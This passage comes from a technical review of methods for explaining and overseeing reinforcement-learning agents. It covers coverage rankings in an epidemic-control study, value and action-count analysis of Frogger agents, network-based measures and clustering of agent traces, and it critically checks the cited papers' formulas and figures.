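- the share of sequences from the test runs that end in the best state, with less than 5% of residents infected, less than 5% in hospital and less than 5% of households in poverty;
- the median reward in the test runs.

The paper gives no formula for unified coverage. The measure cannot be a simple average, because plain TD3 would then have had to cover 109% of the state-action pairs in one experiment.

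In that experiment, 800 highly effective masks were available for the 1,000 residents. The results were:

| Algorithm | Mean training reward | States covered, of 45 | Unified coverage | Best sequences | Median test reward | Total of positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2.853 | 13 | 68.7% | 34.6% | 2.814 | 9 |
| TD3, both uncertain | 2.940 | 5 | 46.3% | 100% | 2.909 | 14 |
| DDPG | 2.938 | 5 | 46.0% | 100% | 2.900 | 15 |
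| DDPG, uncertain states | 2.871 | 7 | 54.2% | 78.6% | 2.812 | 15 |
| DDPG, both uncertain | 1.946 | 14 | 48.6% | 0% | 1.934 | 18 |
| TD3, uncertain states | 1.920 | 13 | 58.2% | 0% | 1.885 | 21 |
| DDPG, uncertain actions | 1.926 | 11 | 54.4% | 0% | 1.907 | 22 |
| TD3, uncertain actions | 1.927 | 7 | 54.0% | 0% | 1.897 | 26 |

The last column adds up each algorithm's ranks on the five measures, and the lowest total is best. The published totals match ranks counted from zero. Plain TD3 comes first, although only about a third of its sequences end in the best state. Two algorithms rank below it even though they have higher rewards and all their sequences end in that state.

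Plain TD3 ranks first only because of the two coverage measures, and would rank fourth without them. Coverage also determines first place in the other experiment for which the paper reports a ranking, which uses only 100 highly effective masks. DDPG with uncertain actions ranks first there, but TD3 with uncertain actions would rank first if coverage were not counted.

Gaur and colleagues treat higher coverage in training as better performance. They argue that mean rewards can be too close to rank algorithms reliably, as with 2.940 and 2.938 here, and that an algorithm with a high reward may have explored poorly. Both concerns are reasonable, but an agent that controls an epidemic will rarely visit the states in which the epidemic is out of control. In both experiments, the algorithm with the highest training reward covered the fewest states or tied for the fewest. Low coverage isn't a reliable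 sign of success either. With few masks, DDPG with uncertain actions covered the most states, 23 of 45, and also had the highest median reward in the tests.

To check their ranking, Gaur and colleagues added measures of how much an algorithm's reward varies and how far it drops in the worst cases. The leading algorithms kept their order, and they take this as evidence that the ranking is robust. But the new total includes the old one, so some agreement was inevitable. With few masks, the added measures alone would rank plain TD3 first and the overall winner third.

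## What do action counts and learned values show about the agent's choices?

Visit counts show where an agent spends its time, but not how strongly it favors one action in a given state or which states it values most. To learn these things, an overseer needs the action counts n(s, a) and the learned values Q and V. These can reveal the goal a policy serves, although the obvious interpretation is sometimes wrong.

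### How firmly the agent chooses

Execution certainty is how concentrated the agent's choice of action is in a state. Sequeira and Gervasio estimate the probability of each action as n(s, a) / n(s), the fraction of visits to state s in which the agent took action a. They then calculate the evenness of these probabilities, which is their entropy divided by ln 4 because Frogger has four actions. They classify execution in a state as certain if the evenness is at most 0.1 and uncertain if it is at least 0.85.

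The agent counts as certain only if it takes the same action on about 97% of its visits to a state. It doesn't count as uncertain if it divides its visits equally between two actions, which gives an evenness of 0.5, or among three, which gives 0.79. It does count as uncertain if it hops north 55% of the time and in each other direction 15% of the time. The label therefore misses cases where the agent is undecided between two actions.

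| | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain executions | 33 | 10 | 2 |
| Share of observations met (calculated) | 9.5% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Uncertain executions | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Share of observations met (calculated) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 7.2% |

Both measures rank the agents in order of performance. The optimized agent is certain in most situations that involve jumping on logs, and least certain when cars trap it near the edge of the road. The fear-water agent is certain only about when to avoid cars, and very uncertain on the logs.

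But the fear-water agent does not jump onto logs in the test games. Its action counts on the logs must come almost entirely from training, and probably from the early games, when the high temperature made its choices close to random. Its uncertainty on the logs therefore reflects past exploration. Pooling training and test counts also affects states that an agent still visits. For the agent described earlier, which tried all four actions in training but always went north in testing, the pooled evenness is 0.77, while the test counts alone would give 0.

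Separating the two sets of records solves only part of the problem, because in testing the agent almost always takes the best action, however small its advantage. Nearly every state would have an evenness close to 0, and the measure could no longer distinguish a close decision from an easy one. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that one could calculate the evenness from normalized Q-values instead. If the four values are 4,000, 3,900, 3,800 and 3,500, dividing each by their sum gives an evenness of 0.999, although the agent would always take the first action. The gap between the two highest Q-values, here 100 points, is easier to interpret.

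High evenness can also mean that the choice hardly matters. For example, a frog on an empty strip of grass may lose nothing by hopping east rather than west. Sequeira and Gervasio interpret uncertain executions as places where an agent may need more training or a person's help, such as when the group of units it commands meets a larger enemy force than any it met in training. If the Q-values are close after thousands of visits, the actions are probably about equally good, but after only ten visits the agent may not have learned the difference yet.

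### Which states the agent values most

The simplest analysis of the values looks for value outliers, with the same rule as for reward outliers but with Q(s, a) in place of the average reward. A more useful one compares each state with its neighbours. A state is a local maximum if V(s) is at least as high as the value of every state that followed it in the records. It is a local minimum if V(s) is at most as high as all of them. Sequeira and Gervasio obtained these results for the three agents:

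| Element | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value outliers (more than 2 standard deviations) | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Local maxima | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Local minima | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean prediction error | 270 | 196 | 30 |
| Prediction outliers (more than 2 standard deviations) | 12 | 27 | 6 |
| Likely sequences | 28 | 8 | 6 |
| Contradictory values | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Contradictory goals | 0 | 0 | 3 |

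The value of a state rises as the frog approaches a lilypad and drops after it arrives, when a new frog starts at the bottom, so the value peaks just before the reward. For the optimized agent, the maxima were states where the frog sits on a log facing a lilypad. The minima were states where a new frog starts, after a death or an arrival, and states where the frog is in a bottom corner of the screen.

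Rare events strongly affect which states are classed as maxima or minima, because every recorded next state counts, however seldom it occurred. A single transition to a more valuable state is enough to stop a state from being a maximum. A state that the agent met only once has just one recorded next state, so it must be a maximum or a minimum.

Starting values can also produce false maxima. The fear-water agent began with every Q at zero and reached no lilypads, so it lost at least one point on each step and its values could only fall. If it never tried one of the four actions in some state, that action still has a Q of zero, so V(s) is zero, the highest value possible for this agent. The state would qualify as a maximum only because the agent had not tried every action there. An overseer should check n(s, a) for every action before treating a maximum as a goal.

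### Why the worst agent has the lowest prediction error

The prediction error of a step measures how far the outcome differed from the agent's estimate. Sequeira and Gervasio present the mean error over all states and actions as a measure of how well the agent can predict the consequences of its actions. By that measure, the fear-water agent, with a mean error of 30 points, predicts them far better than the optimized agent, with 270.

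Their explanation is that the two better agents met extreme situations in training, where the choice of action determined whether the reward was very high or very low. The fear-water agent never receives the 5,000 points for a lilypad and soon stops risking the 10,000-point penalty. Most of its steps cost one point and lead to a state of similar value, so its choice of action usually makes little difference.

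Errors can be large even when the learned values are correct. In the earlier example, a hop towards a log had a value of 4,000, and the one frog in twenty that drowned produced an error of −1,500. If 4,000 is the correct average, the other nineteen hops must each produce an error of about +79. The signed errors then average zero, but their average size is 150 points. The published averages are probably average sizes, because they are positive even for the fear-water agent. That agent's values only fell during training, which would normally make the signed average negative.

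Nor does a small error guarantee accurate values. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, studied this for the Bellman error, which is the prediction error averaged over everything that could happen next. With their sign convention (estimate minus outcome), they show that

Bellman error = Δ(s, a) − γ × (average Δ of the next state and action),

where Δ is the difference between the estimated and the true value. Suppose every value is 1,000 points too high and γ = 0.9. The Bellman error is 1,000 − 900, or only 100 points, because the mistake in the next value cancels most of the mistake in the present one. With γ = 0.99, it would be 10 points.

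Missing records can hide mistakes in the learned values. Fujimoto and colleagues give the example of a world with two states and no rewards, so every true value is zero. If the records contain only the step from the first state to the second, setting the first value to any number C and the second to C/γ makes the Bellman error on that step zero. They also compared learning methods on a million transitions collected with the policy they were evaluating. The method that directly minimized the Bellman error achieved the lowest Bellman error, but its values were less accurate than those of a method with a higher Bellman error.

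Prediction error is more useful for following a single agent through training. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that a falling average indicates learning, and a steady or rising one indicates either a problem or an unpredictable environment. But an agent also makes large errors when it discovers a large reward, which is just when it is improving. The optimized agent learned to reach the lilypads around the 1,250th game, about five-eighths of the way through training. An overseer should therefore plot the error next to the score.

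Prediction outliers, the pairs with unusually high or low errors, are worth examining more closely. The high-vision agent has 27 of them, more than twice as many as the optimized agent, although its average error is lower.

### Likely routes from bad states to good ones

An overseer may also want to know whether the agent can get from a minimum to a maximum. Sequeira and Gervasio build a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are recorded actions, weighted by the probability of the next state. They then search for the most likely route from a starting state to each target state.

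Each step has two sources of uncertainty, the agent's choice and its result. If a frog hops north on 95% of its visits to a state, and the hop lands on a log 95% of the time, the step has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.9. The probability of the whole route is the product over its steps:

p = Π π̂(a | s) P̂(s′ | s, a),

where π̂(a | s) is the estimated probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The accepted manuscript prints a sum instead of a product, which must be a mistake. Two steps of 0.9 would add up to 1.8, which is not a possible probability, while their product is 0.81. A sum would also favour long routes. Ten steps of 0.5 add up to 5, although the agent would complete that route only about once in a thousand attempts.

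The search uses a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest path through a network. The algorithm adds up lengths, which can't be negative, so the search converts each step's probability p to a length of −ln p. This is never negative because p is at most 1. The shortest path is the most likely one because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. For example, a step with a probability of 0.9 has a length of about 0.105. Two such steps have a total length of about 0.211, which converts back to a probability of e^(−0.211), or 0.81, the same as 0.9 × 0.9.

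When there are several maxima, the analysis selects the one with the highest p × V. A maximum worth 3,000 points that the agent reaches with probability 0.6 scores 1,800, so it ranks above one worth 5,000 with probability 0.3, which scores 1,500. This rule fails if the values are negative, as the fear-water agent's probably are. If two maxima are both worth −100, one with probability 0.9 scores −90 and one with probability 0.1 scores −10, so the rule selects the route the agent is less likely to take. Ranking by probability alone would avoid this.

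Sequeira and Gervasio cite the optimized agent's 28 sequences as a first sign that it understands the task better than the high-vision agent, which has eight, and the fear-water agent, which has six. However, these counts may mostly reflect how many minima and maxima each agent has. The optimized agent has four minima and seven maxima, which make 28 pairs, and the fear-water agent has two minima and three maxima, which make six. The high-vision agent has eight sequences but only six pairs, so the number of pairs cannot fully explain the counts.

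A likely route may also be one that no frog ever took. The search can join a hop that succeeds only in slow traffic at level 1 to one that the agent made only at level 4, because the observations do not include the level. An overseer can check for this by looking for the whole sequence in the traces.

The probability of the most likely route to a goal can understate the agent's chance of getting there. If a frog can reach a lilypad by three separate routes, each with a probability of 0.3, the most likely route has a probability of 0.3 but the frog arrives 90% of the time. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, therefore calculate the probability that the agent will achieve a goal from a given state by adding up the probabilities of all routes to it. They work backwards from the goal, multiplying the probabilities along each route and ignoring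 contributions below about 0.0001. A person has to propose each goal, which consists of a set of states and an action to take there, such as delivering soup in a cooking game. For an overseer who needs to predict the agent's behaviour, this total is more useful than the probability of the most likely route, though it too depends on how well the states describe the situation.

### Comparing what the agent values with what people expect

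Contradiction analysis looks for places where the learned values differ from what an observer would expect. One version compares the values of the actions in a state with their immediate rewards. Sequeira and Gervasio convert both into distributions over the actions and calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q).

In this formula, P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average, and H is the entropy with logarithms to base 2. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. For two actions with rewards of 3 and 1 and values of 100 and 300, the distributions are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), and the divergence is 1 − 0.81, or 0.19. This is a low score for two opposite rankings, so the threshold has to be chosen carefully.

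The conversion also needs care when rewards are negative. If three hops each have a reward of -1 and the fourth, which kills the frog, has a reward of -201, dividing each reward by the total gives the deadly hop 98.5% of the distribution. Sequeira and Gervasio do not specify how they normalize the numbers. One solution is to subtract the lowest reward from every reward before dividing.

A contradiction of this kind is not necessarily a fault, since an agent learns a value function in order to give up immediate rewards for later ones. The optimized agent has eight contradictory values and the fear-water agent only one. Sequeira and Gervasio want to use these contradictions to justify surprising choices, for example by showing that an action with a low reward leads to a subgoal.

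The other version compares the agent's maxima with a list of goals from its designer. In Frogger, the list contains every observation with a lilypad to the north. All the maxima of the optimized and high-vision agents are on the list, but none of the fear-water agent's three maxima are. The highest of the three is an observation from the western end of the grass strip before the river, with water to the north, a car to the south, nothing to the east and the edge of the screen to the west. The agent's lowest minimum is an observation with cars all around the frog.

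This result gives the overseer a reason to examine the river. The very low Q-values for hopping into the water, together with the large penalty in the reward rules, suggest that the penalty is badly chosen. The maxima alone would not support that conclusion, because an agent that had never found the lilypads would also have the wrong maxima.

By a rough calculation, the penalty alone may not have caused the failure. Suppose a crossing takes four hops onto logs and a safe fifth hop onto a lilypad, with γ = 0.9, and ignore per-step penalties and everything after the arrival or death. If each hop onto a log drowns the frog 5% of the time, attempting the crossing is worth about +1,070 points with the 10,000-point penalty for drowning. If the risk is 10% per hop, it is worth about −850. At the lower risk, an agent that knew about the lilypads should still cross, so the fear-water agent's low starting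 values may have contributed to the failure. Retraining it with the normal penalty and the same starting values would help separate the two causes.

The diagnosis also relied on a person who knew what the goals should be. Without the list of intended goals, the observation at the western end of the grass would be just another local maximum, and nothing would show that it was a mistake. Finding no contradictory goals also does not mean that an agent is competent. The high-vision agent has none, yet it often runs out of moves.

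A person can also list behaviour that the agent should avoid. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) does this for 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each, using the method that adds up all routes to a goal. The safe goals include stopping for pedestrians at a crossing. The unsafe goals include ignoring a stop sign, defined as doing anything other than braking or stopping when the car is moving near the sign and no traffic light applies. An overseer can then calculate, for any recorded situation, how likely the car is to go on to do something forbidden, instead of waiting for an unexpected maximum.

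Gaps in the data can make such a list inaccurate. The map data that Montese and colleagues used did not include the colour of traffic lights, so they assumed every light was red. A car that correctly drives through a green light therefore counts as failing to stop.

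## How are agents analysed when there are too many states to count?

Visit counts work for Frogger because its agents meet only a few hundred different observations. An agent that observes images, or continuous quantities such as angles and speeds, hardly ever meets the same state twice. *Understanding the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Stork, Zaefferer and colleagues, 2020) compared a small maze with a task in which a cart has to balance a pendulum. The agents met 22 different states in the maze and about 30 million in the pendulum task.

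A computer could store a table with 30 million rows, but it would be misleading, because every transition and every choice looks certain when the agent visits each state only once, even if it acts at random. Coverage also becomes meaningless. In the video game Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, one observation consists of four greyscale images of 84 × 84 pixels. With 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible observations has about 68,000 digits, so any agent's coverage is practically zero.

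Dividing each quantity into a few ranges, as Gaur and colleagues did for their epidemic, helps only when there are few quantities. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, observes 11 quantities. Dividing each into five ranges would give 5¹¹ combinations, or about 49 million. A million recorded steps could cover at most about 2% of them. Researchers have therefore used measurements from the agent's neural networks, or grouped similar states and counted the groups.

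### Seven measures from the agent's networks

Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, describe a toolkit that records the outputs of the agent's networks at every time-step and converts them into as many as seven scores. The scores should lie between −1 and 1. No state has to occur twice, but each score requires an algorithm that learns the right quantity:

| Measure | What the agent must have learned | Formula |
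|---|---|---|
| Value | a value function | 2V₀₁ − 1 |
| Confidence | a probability for each action | 1 − 2J |
| Goal conduciveness | a value function | sin(arctan(100 × change in V₀₁ per step)) |
| Incongruity | a value function | (r + γV(now) − V(one step ago)) / range of rewards |
| Riskiness | Q-values | highest Q − lowest Q |
| Riskiness (substitute) | a probability for each action | 2(p₁ − p₂) − 1 |
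| Stochasticity | a distribution of future reward for each action | average over the actions of 1 − 4\|D − 0.5\| |
| Familiarity | K models that predict the next state | 1 − (2/K²) Σ d(i, j) |

V₀₁ is the value rescaled so that the lowest value in all the traces is 0 and the highest is 1. J is the evenness of the action probabilities, and p₁ and p₂ are the two largest of these probabilities. D measures the spread of a distribution, and d(i, j) is the distance between the predictions of models i and j, which ranges from 0 to 1.

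The value score shows how near the agent is to its goals, according to its value function. If the values in the traces run from −200 to 4,800, a state valued at 1,050 is a quarter of the way up and scores −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding a single state valued at 9,800 to the traces would lower that score to −0.75. The scale also hides any error that affects all states equally, since a network whose estimates are all 1,000 points too high gives the same scores as a correct one. Sequeira and Gervasio want to compute the measures while the agent is running. For the value score, this means fixing the range beforehand from earlier traces.

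Confidence replaces execution certainty. It comes from the probabilities in the finished policy, so exploration during training does not distort it. Suppose the policy gives four actions the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their entropy is 0.940, and dividing by ln 4 gives an evenness of 0.68. The confidence is 1 − 2 × 0.68, or −0.36, so an agent can score below zero even if it takes the same action 70% of the time. If the other three actions stay equally likely, the most likely action needs a probability of about 0.81 for the confidence to reach zero. Confidence is also zero when the policy splits evenly between two of the four actions, since the evenness is then 0.5. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the toolkit replaces evenness with another measure of spread.

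Goal conduciveness uses the last three steps to measure how fast the value is rising or falling. A rise of 1% of the range per step scores 0.71 and a rise of 5% scores 0.98, so the measure hardly distinguishes quick changes from sudden ones.

Incongruity is the prediction error from the Frogger analysis, divided by the range of rewards. The frog that drowned had an error of −1,500, so with a reward range of 5,200 points its incongruity is −0.29. Incongruity can still fall below −1. If an agent earns at most one point per step, expects 50 more points and then fails without warning, its incongruity is about −50.

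Riskiness should be high where a wrong action would do great harm. The difference between the best and worst Q-values measures this directly. For algorithms that learn only action probabilities, Sequeira and Gervasio substitute the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely actions, which is 0.6 in the example above and gives a score of 0.2. They suggest that this can reveal a particularly undesirable action, but the formula ignores the least likely action, so it is a second measure of confidence. For example, probabilities of 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.01 score −1, the lowest possible, although the policy almost never takes the fourth action.

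Computing stochasticity requires a distributional algorithm, which estimates the probability of each amount of future reward, not just the average. The index D is 0 if all the probability is on one amount, about 0.5 if it is spread evenly, and 1 if half is on the lowest amount and half on the highest. Because the stochasticity formula peaks at D = 0.5, an action that brings either the highest or the lowest reward with equal probability scores −1, the same as an action whose reward is certain. An overseer worried about such gambles should look at D itself.

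Familiarity is the measure closest to a visit count. It requires the agent to have several models of its environment, each trained on a different sample of its experience. The models should agree where the agent has plenty of experience, and full agreement scores 1. Full disagreement scores above −1 because the sum also compares each model with itself. With five models, the minimum is 1 − 2 × 20/25 = −0.6. The models can also agree and all be wrong, because their samples come from the same experience.

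### Three agents with a thousand traces each

Sequeira and Gervasio trained one agent for each of three tasks, deliberately stopping short of optimal performance, and recorded 1,000 traces of each agent. The Breakout agent had a mean reward of 110 with a standard deviation of 143. The Hopper agent, which has to jump forward without falling, was much more consistent, with a mean of 3,415 and a standard deviation of 105. The third agent commanded an army in the strategy game StarCraft II. It had to destroy an enemy command centre and could capture buildings to gain tanks or aircraft. It won 36% of its games, lost all its units in 25%, and ran out of time in 39%.

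Only Hopper's algorithm learns everything the seven measures require, so the StarCraft agent has no stochasticity or familiarity scores, and the Breakout agent has no familiarity score.

Hopper's mean confidence was −0.8. This could indicate a hesitant agent, but low confidence can also mean that the choice hardly matters, as with the frog on an empty strip of grass. Hopper's confidence in the force on the foot joint, for example, rises to about 0.3 as the robot prepares to jump and is lowest in mid-air, when the foot has little effect.

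Comparisons between agents are less reliable. Hopper's mean value score was above 0.5 and the other two agents' means were negative, which Sequeira and Gervasio attribute largely to Hopper's better performance. But each agent's scale runs from its own lowest value to its own highest, so a poor agent that spends most of its time near the top of a low range would also score well. Mean incongruity was close to zero for all three agents, which Sequeira and Gervasio attribute to the lack of randomness in the rewards. But as with the hops towards the log, signed errors average zero for any accurate value function, so the average size of the errors would be a better test.

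### Grouping whole runs

Sequeira and Gervasio also used the scores to group the Breakout traces, each of which ends when the agent loses one of its five lives. They averaged each of the six measures over each trace and used these averages to calculate the distance between every pair of traces. They then applied hierarchical clustering, which starts with each trace in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups.

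To decide when to stop merging, they used the silhouette score. For each trace this is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The average score was best with 14 groups. Sequeira and Gervasio chose to present five, because that gave a better balance between the number of groups and their sizes:

| Group | Traces | Lives left | Score | Length in steps |
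|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the game, little progress | 451 | 3.53 ± 0.75 | 12 ± 13 | 248 ± 238 |
| Early in the game, high score | 226 | 3.72 ± 0.45 | 318 ± 29 | 2,879 ± 1,131 |
| Ball destroys the wall from above | 70 | 1 ± 0 | 359 ± 0 | 740 ± 0 |
| Late in the game, few bricks left | 190 | 0.33 ± 0.47 | 29 ± 15 | 332 ± 181 |
| Ball lost at the lower right | 63 | 2 ± 0 | 37 ± 0 | 166 ± 0 |

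The scores are for single lives. Combining the five rows reproduces the overall figure of 110 ± 143, so that figure is also per life rather than per game.

The 70 traces in which the ball destroys the wall from above all have the same score, length and number of lives. The 63 in which the agent loses the ball at the lower right also match one another on all three. Each group is almost certainly one run repeated, because a policy that always takes the best action will play out the same way from the same start if the game has no randomness. The 133 traces therefore contain about as much information as two, which leaves at most 869 distinct traces. The 70 copies show that the agent often ended up in that situation, but they give only one example of what it does there.

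There may be many more copies. The averages imply that about 63 of the early, high-scoring traces had three lives left and about 63 of the late traces had one. These and the 63 traces with two lives left would fit a single game that the agent played identically 63 times.

Copies also distort the silhouette score. A trace in a group of exact copies has a = 0, so it gets the maximum score of 1. The score therefore favours putting each set of copies in its own group, which may be one reason 14 groups scored better than five. An overseer should remove the copies before clustering and report how many there were.

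An earlier paper, *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022), clustered the StarCraft traces without averaging them first. It used dynamic time warping, which matches each step of one run to one or more steps of another, so that a slow and a fast version of the same behaviour count as similar. Unlike averaging, this preserves the order of events, so it can distinguish growing confidence from fading confidence. The best partition had eight groups, but one of them held a single trace, so the paper analysed the second-best, which had seven groups, one of them with only three traces.

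Across the seven groups, the riskiness substitute adds little information beyond confidence, because the correlation between the two is 0.998 when calculated from the published group averages. Value was more informative, averaging about zero in the two groups where the agent captured aircraft and −0.39 or lower in the other five.

### Which features of the task affect the measures

To find out what in the game caused a low score, Sequeira and Gervasio described each moment of the StarCraft games with 529 features that a person can understand, such as the health of each army and its distance from the command centre. They trained a separate model, made of many small decision trees, to predict each measure from these features. They then applied SHAP, a method that calculates how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

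SHAP adds the features to the prediction in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. Suppose the average value score is 0. Knowing that the agent is attacking raises the prediction to 0.2, knowing that it is close to the target raises it to 0.1, and knowing both raises it to 0.5. Attacking adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its contribution is 0.3. Closeness adds 0.1 or 0.3, so its contribution is 0.2. The two contributions add up to the prediction of 0.5.

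For the value score, the most important features were the distance to the command centre and to the enemy, the health of both armies, and whether the agent was attacking the command centre. The same method also works for a single moment. In one game, confidence in commanding the aircraft dropped suddenly around step 85. The features linked to the drop, and the replay, showed that the aircraft had turned away from the command centre while the ground units fought enemy infantry. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that the aircraft had to help the ground units. This is plausible, but SHAP cannot establish it, because SHAP explains the predictions of the second model, and a feature can help predict confidence without affecting it.

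That model may also be less accurate than it seems. Sequeira and Gervasio trained it on a random 80% of the time-steps and tested it on the rest. About 96% of the test steps inside a trace therefore have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data, and neighbouring steps are nearly identical. It would be fairer to test the model on whole games that it wasn't trained on. The papers report about 1.3 million training examples, but the correct number is probably about 130,000, because 1,000 traces with an average length of 160 steps contain only 160,000 steps in total. Even with the random split, the models predicted goal conduciveness and incongruity poorly, and Sequeira and Gervasio left both out of the analysis.

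They call the experiments a necessary first step towards identifying what the measures can reveal. They did not run a user study, so it is still unknown whether the scores, the groups or the SHAP values would help an overseer understand an agent better.

### Grouping similar states

Treating similar states as one makes counting possible again. An early example is *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor, 2016). According to *Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026), the 2016 paper clustered the internal representations of deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate Q-values, and so reduced a policy to a smaller Markov decision process. Comparing internal representations instead of pixels can group screens that look different but that the network processes in much the same way.

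Other researchers built interactive tools that draw the states on a map. Early ones were often specific to a task, such as DQNViz, which shows the movements of the paddle in Breakout. *VISITOR* (Metz, Bykovets and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool meant for any environment. It places similar states near each other in two dimensions, connects successive states with lines and proposes clusters for the user to name. All eight experts who tried it found the moment in Breakout when the ball breaks through the wall. However, they relied heavily on an ordinary graph of the rewards, and the map often confused them until Metz and colleagues added simpler views. In the submarine game Seaquest, only two of five experts noticed that the agent has to collect divers before it can refill its oxygen. The map also doesn't show states that the agent never visited.

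In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) group stretches of behaviour. They train a neural network to read sequences of up to 60 states and actions and replace each step with one of a fixed set of codes, 16 for a simple grid world and 128 for more complex tasks. Another part of the network learns to predict the following states from the codes, so the codes must retain whatever is useful for prediction. The codes become the nodes of a graph, which spectral clustering divides into groups with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups.

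The strength of the connection from code i to code j is

w = (frequency of transitions from i to j) + λ × (distance between i and j)².

The second term should keep similar codes together, but as printed it does the opposite. With λ = 0.4, two codes at a distance of 0.1 gain 0.004 from it, while two codes at a distance of 2 gain 1.6. This may just be a misprint, but anyone using the method should check the source code first.

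Rishav and colleagues found ten groups in Seaquest, ten for a simulated running robot and twelve in the grid world. Some groups have a clear meaning, such as crossing lava or filling up with oxygen, but others do not, and three of the Seaquest groups share the label "exploration variety". The researchers attribute the many exploration groups to their data, which came from partly trained agents. They also chose λ to make the groups interpretable, so the groups' interpretability is weak evidence that the method finds real behaviours.

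To explain a single action, they train a separate model to imitate each group and attribute the action to the group whose model comes closest to reproducing it. They report high accuracy without giving figures, and it is unclear what a correct answer would be, because a submarine may make the same move left to attack or to escape.

Grouping states can also correct for uneven visits. The method in *ORCAID* (2026) replaces each crowded region of visited states with one central point before deriving rules from a policy. This prevents the starting area from dominating the rules, but it also discards information about where the agent spends its time.

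### Do the groups mean anything?

A clustering algorithm such as k-means will divide even random data into as many groups as the user requests. Checking whether the groups correspond to anything real requires information the algorithm did not use. The Breakout groups pass such a check to some extent, because they differ greatly in score and remaining lives, neither of which was an input. But the clustering did use the value function, which estimates future score. The StarCraft result is more convincing because the groups formed two large branches according to the type of infantry the agent started with, which was not an input.

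The number of groups often depends on the analyst's choices. *Learning from the Test* (2026) clusters runs from starting states that had exposed faults in trained agents. It merges two groups if the distance between them is below a threshold, and it tries thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30% of the largest distance. The number of groups necessarily fell as the threshold rose, but a simulated walking robot still had hundreds of groups at 30%. A claim that an agent has seven behaviours should therefore state the threshold used.

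How similar two agents appear also depends on the states in which they are compared. Stork and colleagues compared their best pendulum agent with the one ranked 1,000th out of 3,648. The two chose different actions in 33% of the states visited by the best agent, 24% of those visited by the agent ranked 2,000th, and only 4% of those visited by the agent ranked 3,500th. The agent ranked 3,500th probably drives the cart out of bounds within a few steps, and the two better agents mostly act alike in such extreme positions.

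In a maze, a grouping of states can be checked independently against the floor plan. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) groups maze positions by which positions the agent is likely to visit afterwards. The boundaries between the groups coincide with the narrow corridors that connect the rooms. This is a good result, but mazes suit the method because a corridor directly limits where the agent can go.

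Robots that handle objects are harder to analyse. Bauer and colleagues cluster short stretches of robot runs and connect the clusters in a graph, estimating the transition probabilities from counts as in Frogger. Their robots learned mainly by imitating people rather than from rewards, but the method requires only the runs, their outcomes and a numerical description of each step. The graph can contain routes that no robot took, for the same reason as in Frogger. Bauer and colleagues therefore offer an alternative, a tree that separates runs that pass through the same clusters in a different order.

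The test of the groups used the opening and closing of the robot's gripper to estimate where each subtask began and ended. A stretch counted as correct if its overlap with an estimated subtask was at least 75% of the total time the two covered. The F₁ score, which combines the share of stretches that were correct with the share of subtasks found, was 0.226 when the clustering used the policy's internal representation, 0.132 with the robot's joint positions and 0.113 with a general-purpose image model. Even with the policy's representation, most of the groups' boundaries did not match the subtasks. The gripper is an imperfect guide, however, since a robot can push a tray without grasping it.

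Overseers have reason to be cautious about attractive graphs. Bauer and colleagues found the graphs easiest to read when they first compressed the policy's representation with UMAP, the technique behind the *VISITOR* map, but the F₁ score was then only 0.160, compared with 0.264 without compression. Even so, 16 of the 18 participants in a study chose the graph over videos when they had the choice, although their decisions about what to teach the robot next were about equally good with either.

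Bauer and colleagues also use the groups to estimate how far a robot has progressed through its task. Across 43 datasets, their estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with the true order in time, compared with 0.769 for a neural network that used the same representation. However, even a grouping that contains no information could get a perfect score, because the formula makes progress rise steadily with time within each group. If a single group contained every step, the estimate would equal the elapsed share of the run, which the test counts as correct.

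For an overseer, the most useful check is probably whether the groups separate successful runs from failures. The StarCraft agent won 36% of its games. If it also won about 36% within every group, the groups would not help an overseer judge when to trust it. The data used for grouping must exclude the outcome, or the check will succeed automatically. *Divergent Paths* (2026), which clusters the steps of agents built on language models, does this for simulated medical cases by leaving out the final step, where the diagnosis reveals the graded answer. The check should also use new runs, not the ones used to form the groups or copies of them.

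## Which situations should be simulated before an agent is explained?

An explanation based on records covers only the situations that somebody simulated. Sequeira and Gervasio let the user decide which history of interaction to analyse. Ordinary test runs are often a poor choice because a trained agent tends to repeat itself. For example, the fear-water agent never jumps onto a log in its 2,000 test games, so an overseer who wants to know what it would do on a log has to get the frog there some other way.

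### What the runs could cover

An overseer could aim to cover any of the following:

| Goal | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every state | Grows with the number of states, and impossible for images or continuous quantities | What the agent does over many steps |
| Every action in every state | Multiplies the cost by the number of actions, and someone must override the agent | Whether the agent would ever take those actions |
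| Combinations of features | 216 pairs of feature values in Frogger, against 1,296 full combinations | Faults that need three features at once, or that depend on something the features leave out |
| Kinds of behaviour | Requires a method for grouping runs | Differences within a group |
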